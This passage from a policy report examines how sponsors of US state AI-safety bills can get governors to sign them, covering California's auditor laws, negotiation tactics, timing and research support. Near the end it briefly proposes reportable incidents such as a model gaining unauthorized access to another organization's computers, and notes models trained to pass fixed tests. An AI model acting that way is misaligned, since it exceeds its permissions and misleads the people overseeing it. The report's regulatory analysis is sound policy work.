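But a sponsor can often try again, as Senator Wiener did in California. Suppose that if either bill fails, there is a 45% chance of a later law worth 6. That makes the follow-up worth 2.7 on average:

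- Strong bill: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2.7 = 4.89
- Moderate bill: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2.7 = 5.34

With a second attempt, the moderate bill is still better, but the strong one now needs only about a 36% chance of being signed to match it. The second attempt helps the strong bill more because it is more likely to fail the first time.

Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. If a veto would attract enough attention to produce a follow-up only when the vetoed bill was strong, the moderate bill is worth 4.8 and the strong one 4.89. New York's chapter amendments also favor starting with a strong bill, because they give the governor an alternative to a veto, though she can use them to weaken a moderate bill too.

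Delay favors the moderate bill, since a follow-up law leaves people unprotected for at least another year.

Nobody can estimate a governor's intentions precisely enough to tell a 30% chance from a 36% chance. The calculation is more useful for finding out why advocates disagree. An advocate who thinks only a ban on unsafe releases would prevent a catastrophe might value the moderate law at 2 instead of 6. The moderate bill's average value is then 1.6, and the strong bill is the better choice even with a 30% chance of being signed. This advocate and a more cautious colleague may prefer different bills even if they agree about what the governor is likely to sign.

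### How audits came back in California

Earlier drafts of four California bills (SB 53, SB 243, AB 1064 and SB 503) required outside audits, but none of those requirements had become law by July 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The committee found a possible explanation in a letter from four business groups, who called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said the field had no agreed standards. Kohler and Klaus reported that critics had similarly objected that the audits in SB 1047 would tie liability to best practices that didn't exist yet.

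Two laws that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, begin to address that objection. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls, processes or systems that companies need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 requires the agency to set rules by January 2028 for choosing "independent verification organizations," which will assess the risks of AI systems.

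Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, though StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) noted that Illinois's law does.

SB 813 changed a great deal before it passed. CalMatters' bill tracker page *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version rewarded developers for having their models certified by requiring courts in injury lawsuits to presume that they had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. A later version replaced this with a seven-member standards commission.

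The governor would have appointed five of the proposed commission's seven members. The advocacy group Encode wanted the legislature to choose some of them, while the California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission and leaves the work to an agency that answers to the governor. Delegating work this way can make a bill easier to sign, but the agency may then write weak rules.

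AB 1405 also became milder. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft would have opened the registry in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only during the audit, although it also bars auditors with conflicts of interest.

These laws should make it easier to require audits later, because opponents will find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to do them. Newsom's September executive order has already moved both deadlines forward to 2027. The federal draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would use similar organizations to check large developers twice a year.

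Illinois required audits without first setting up a registry, so California may not have needed to start with one. Opponents can now ask legislators to wait until the registry is working. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed even California's voluntary framework, while OpenAI supported both bills.

California did make audits mandatory for companion chatbots when Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, the day after he signed the two auditing laws. The sponsors kept the audits and the right to sue but accepted limits on both. An earlier version would have sent every audit report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual summary, according to the bill digests on CalMatters (2026). Under the final law, the attorney general can get a report only by requesting it for cause, and must keep it confidential.

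The earlier version would also have let families seek punitive damages and required companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors. The digest of the final law mentions neither provision. The right to sue was less of a breakthrough than it seems, because Newsom had accepted one the year before in SB 243, which let families sue chatbot companies, according to Assemblymember Wicks's office (2026).

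### Working with the governor's office

Sponsors can ask the governor's staff for objections before a committee settles the text. Governor Pritzker's administration helped draft the Illinois law he signed, while Governor Polis vetoed a Colorado social media bill whose sponsors had rejected his office's suggestions. Pritzker already favored regulation, though, so his administration's involvement may not be the only reason he signed.

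The governor's staff may ask for changes the governor doesn't need, and they may sometimes be bluffing. A sponsor can ask them to put each objection in writing, suggest replacement wording and say whether the governor would veto the bill over that objection. The wording of presidents' veto threats was a good guide to whether a veto followed, and governors' staff may choose their words just as carefully.

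Legislators can also base a bill on a report that the governor commissioned. SB 53 drew on the report of Newsom's working group, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presented SB 813 as carrying out one of the group's main recommendations. A governor would look inconsistent if he vetoed a bill for following his own experts' advice.

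However, provisions the report recommends can still be cut from a bill, as SB 53's audits were. A governor can also use a panel of experts to soften the impact of a veto, as Newsom did when he rejected SB 1047. Sponsors therefore do best to publish a draft soon after the report appears, before the report becomes a reason for further study.

Sponsors can also combine their bill with the governor's own proposals, as Senator Maroney did in Connecticut in 2026, so that a veto would block those proposals too. But the added parts can bring new opponents. California's and Colorado's constitutions limit each bill to a single subject, so sponsors there have less freedom to combine proposals. A governor who doesn't much want the added parts, or could easily pass them separately, has little reason to accept the rest.

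### Deciding what to give up

A sponsor needs to rank provisions before talks begin, by how much good each would do and how strongly the governor objects to it. Suppose a governor values the rest of a bill at 5 points and will sign it as long as the objections add up to no more than that:

| Provision | Benefit | Governor's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Early reports of stolen model weights | 4 | 1 |
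| Outside audits | 5 | 4 |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | 6 | 6 |

The ban has the largest benefit, but the governor would veto any bill that included it, even if the sponsor gave up everything else. The reports and audits have a combined benefit of 9, and the governor would sign a bill with both.

Negotiators who haven't ranked their priorities may fight hard for changes that matter little. In the RAISE Act, New York's legislators got "approach" changed to "handle" but didn't get early reports of stolen model weights, though they may have tried for both.

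Members of a coalition will rank provisions differently, as Senator Winfield's objections to Connecticut's 2025 bill showed. A sponsor should settle these disagreements in advance and keep the agreed ranking private, because a governor's office that saw it would know which provisions the sponsor would give up.

Precise definitions can meet a governor's objections without weakening a bill's protections much. Newsom found SB 7 too broad and Hochul found the original RAISE Act too vague, but Connecticut's 2026 law leaves much less room for such complaints. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the law's rules on AI companions exclude customer service chatbots, simple voice assistants and video game characters that can't discuss subjects such as mental health. The rules on automated employment decisions exclude ordinary office software. Generative AI systems have to label synthetic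 content only if they have more than a million monthly users.

These limits also helped win votes. Several House Republicans supported the Connecticut bill because it addressed many of their worries about small businesses, CT Mirror reported. But precision isn't always necessary. Newsom signed SB 947 even though, according to WilmerHale, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that it had "overly broad definitions or undefined standards."

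Exact limits also create gaps, such as the one New York's revenue test leaves for startups. Sponsors can reduce this problem by having an agency review the limits every year, as SB 53 does, or by letting the agency change them within bounds the legislature sets.

### Timing and votes

Passing a bill early in the session leaves time to override a veto or send the governor a revised version, but none of the AI bills covered here shows that this works. Early delivery can even make a veto more likely, because the executive can still hope for a better offer. New York's sponsors also have little control over the timing.

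The best reason to finish early may be to leave time for negotiation. Colorado's Senator Rodriguez introduced revisions late in the session in both 2025 and 2026. Only the 2026 revision passed, partly because a working group had already settled its main points.

A large legislative majority does not guarantee a signature. Hochul vetoed New York's bill on AI accuracy warnings after it had passed almost unanimously. Newsom did sign two California bills that had wide support. The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the Senate passed an earlier version of SB 1119 by 39 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

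Sponsors can also concede too much for extra votes, as Maroney did in 2025 when he won Republican support but failed to persuade Lamont. It may be more useful to recruit people the governor listens to, such as an attorney general, a union leader or a major AI company.

A late start date can make a strict bill easier to sign, but in Colorado it also gave opponents time to replace the law. Staggering the start dates of different duties is safer because at least some can take effect before opponents have time to weaken the law.

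Connecticut's 2026 law phases in its duties. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that from October 2026 frontier developers may not punish whistleblowers, that by January 2027 large ones must have an anonymous reporting channel, and that in October 2027 employers must begin disclosing automated decisions. Until the end of 2027, the attorney general can give employers 60 days to correct a violation. Starting with inexpensive duties gives companies less reason to seek a delay, but the costlier duties could still be delayed before they take effect.

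### Going around the governor

In California, supporters of a bill can put their own proposal on the ballot, and the governor can't veto a law that voters pass. Even the prospect of a ballot measure can make opponents more willing to negotiate with the legislature. The California Chamber of Commerce's letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (April 2026) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but called it an "important step in the right direction." The letter contrasted the legislature, where all sides could take part, with recently proposed ballot measures. This suggests that the proposals gave business groups a reason to prefer a bill, though they may have wanted some protections for children anyway.

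A ballot measure is a risky way to write technical rules. California's legislature can't change one without another public vote unless the measure allows it, so a poor definition could stay in force while AI systems change. Sponsors can reduce that risk by letting the legislature amend the measure, but they would still need to pay for signatures and a campaign, probably against well-funded opponents. Connecticut and New York don't let citizens put laws on the statewide ballot.

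Advocates can also wait for a governor with different views. California's next governor, Xavier Becerra, sounds open to stricter rules. But a new governor may want to show legislators early that he or she is willing to veto bills, and may back away from campaign promises after hearing from opponents.

Waiting also delays the law's benefits. Suppose a new governor would raise the strong bill's chance of signature from 30% to 50%. Its average value would rise from 3 to 5, slightly more than the moderate bill's 4.8. But if a year's delay reduced the law's total benefit by a tenth, the strong bill would be worth only 4.5. A sponsor could instead pass the moderate bill now and try to strengthen it under the new governor, provided the first law doesn't make legislators think the problem is solved.

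### Does conceding early invite more cuts?

A sponsor who makes concessions early may face new demands. The governor's staff can treat the weaker bill as the starting point and ask the sponsor to give up half of what remains. They may also conclude that the sponsor will accept almost anything, which gives the governor a reason to hold out for more.

Several cases support this objection. Wiener's amendments to SB 1047 did not prevent a veto, and Maroney's cuts in 2025 did not satisfy Lamont. The companies that rejected Rodriguez's offer in May 2025 got a weaker law a year later.

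However, these concessions did not get any of the three sponsors a promise that the governor would sign or that opponents would stop fighting. When Wiener made his amendments, Newsom had not yet explained what he objected to. Conceding nothing would not necessarily have worked better, since Newsom and Lamont might have rejected the stronger bills too.

A sponsor can offer to delete a duty if the governor agrees to support the rest of the bill, rather than deleting it in the hope of avoiding a veto. Maroney's 2026 bill followed this pattern more closely, because the final text came with a deal with Lamont. A public promise to sign is better than a private one, since a governor who breaks a public promise will have to explain why.

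Sponsors should fix drafting mistakes early and save real concessions for negotiations. A sponsor loses little by correcting an unclear definition or removing a penalty that would rarely apply, and leaving such mistakes in the bill gives a reluctant governor an easy reason to veto it. Sponsors should also decide in advance when to stop conceding. If the governor's last demand would leave a law little better than existing rules in other states, accepting a veto and trying again may be better.

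### What safety researchers can supply

Governors often object that a rule is vague, costly or inconsistent with the evidence. Safety researchers can help sponsors answer each objection, especially if they start before the bill reaches the governor.

Researchers can propose a measurable test to replace a vague standard such as "unreasonable risk." For example, a bill could require testing for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, then use the results to determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

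Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal in a June 2026 essay that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted. He called for outside testing of large models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Researchers would still have to specify the tests, what counts as a dangerous result, and how often a test gives the wrong answer. A fixed test can become outdated, or developers can train their models to pass it, so the law should let an agency replace it.

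**Earlier incident reports.** Researchers can draft a definition of a reportable incident based on a dangerous event, instead of the injury that existing laws usually require. For example, a developer might have to report when an outsider obtains a model's weights, or when a model gains access to another organization's computers without permission.

Drafters can then test the bill's definition of a reportable incident on past incidents. The definition should cover OpenAI's 2026 breach of Hugging Face but not every harmless error inside a test environment. If a company's records show that it would have produced thousands of reports in a year, the definition needs narrowing. A governor may find such a test more convincing than a general warning about catastrophe.

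Opponents of a bill often have a figure for its cost, as they did in Virginia, while supporters have none. Researchers can estimate the cost of each duty separately. For example, if an audit takes six people ten weeks and each person costs $10,000 a week, it costs $600,000. That is 0.12% of annual revenue for a company at the usual $500 million threshold for coverage. The real figure could be much higher if auditors need to run expensive tests, so researchers should publish their assumptions and ask companies to correct them. Researchers should also estimate what the duty might prevent, even if only as a range.

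Researchers can also help answer the objection that few people are qualified to audit AI systems. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to consult working groups on standards and on the criteria for choosing verification organizations. Researchers who join these groups could push for independent evaluators to have access to unpublished risk reports and the freedom to publish criticism, both of which Anthropic has proposed. Researchers who accept money from a developer should disclose it and not audit that developer.

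A sponsor may have only days to answer a governor's redline, as with the RAISE Act. Researchers can prepare by comparing the bill with the texts the governor is most likely to borrow from, such as another state's law.

When the redline arrives, they can tell the sponsor within a day or two which dangers each change would leave uncovered. They should also identify changes that improve the bill, so the sponsor can accept those at once and spend the remaining days on the ones that matter. A sponsor negotiating against a deadline needs a short list with replacement wording, not a long critique.
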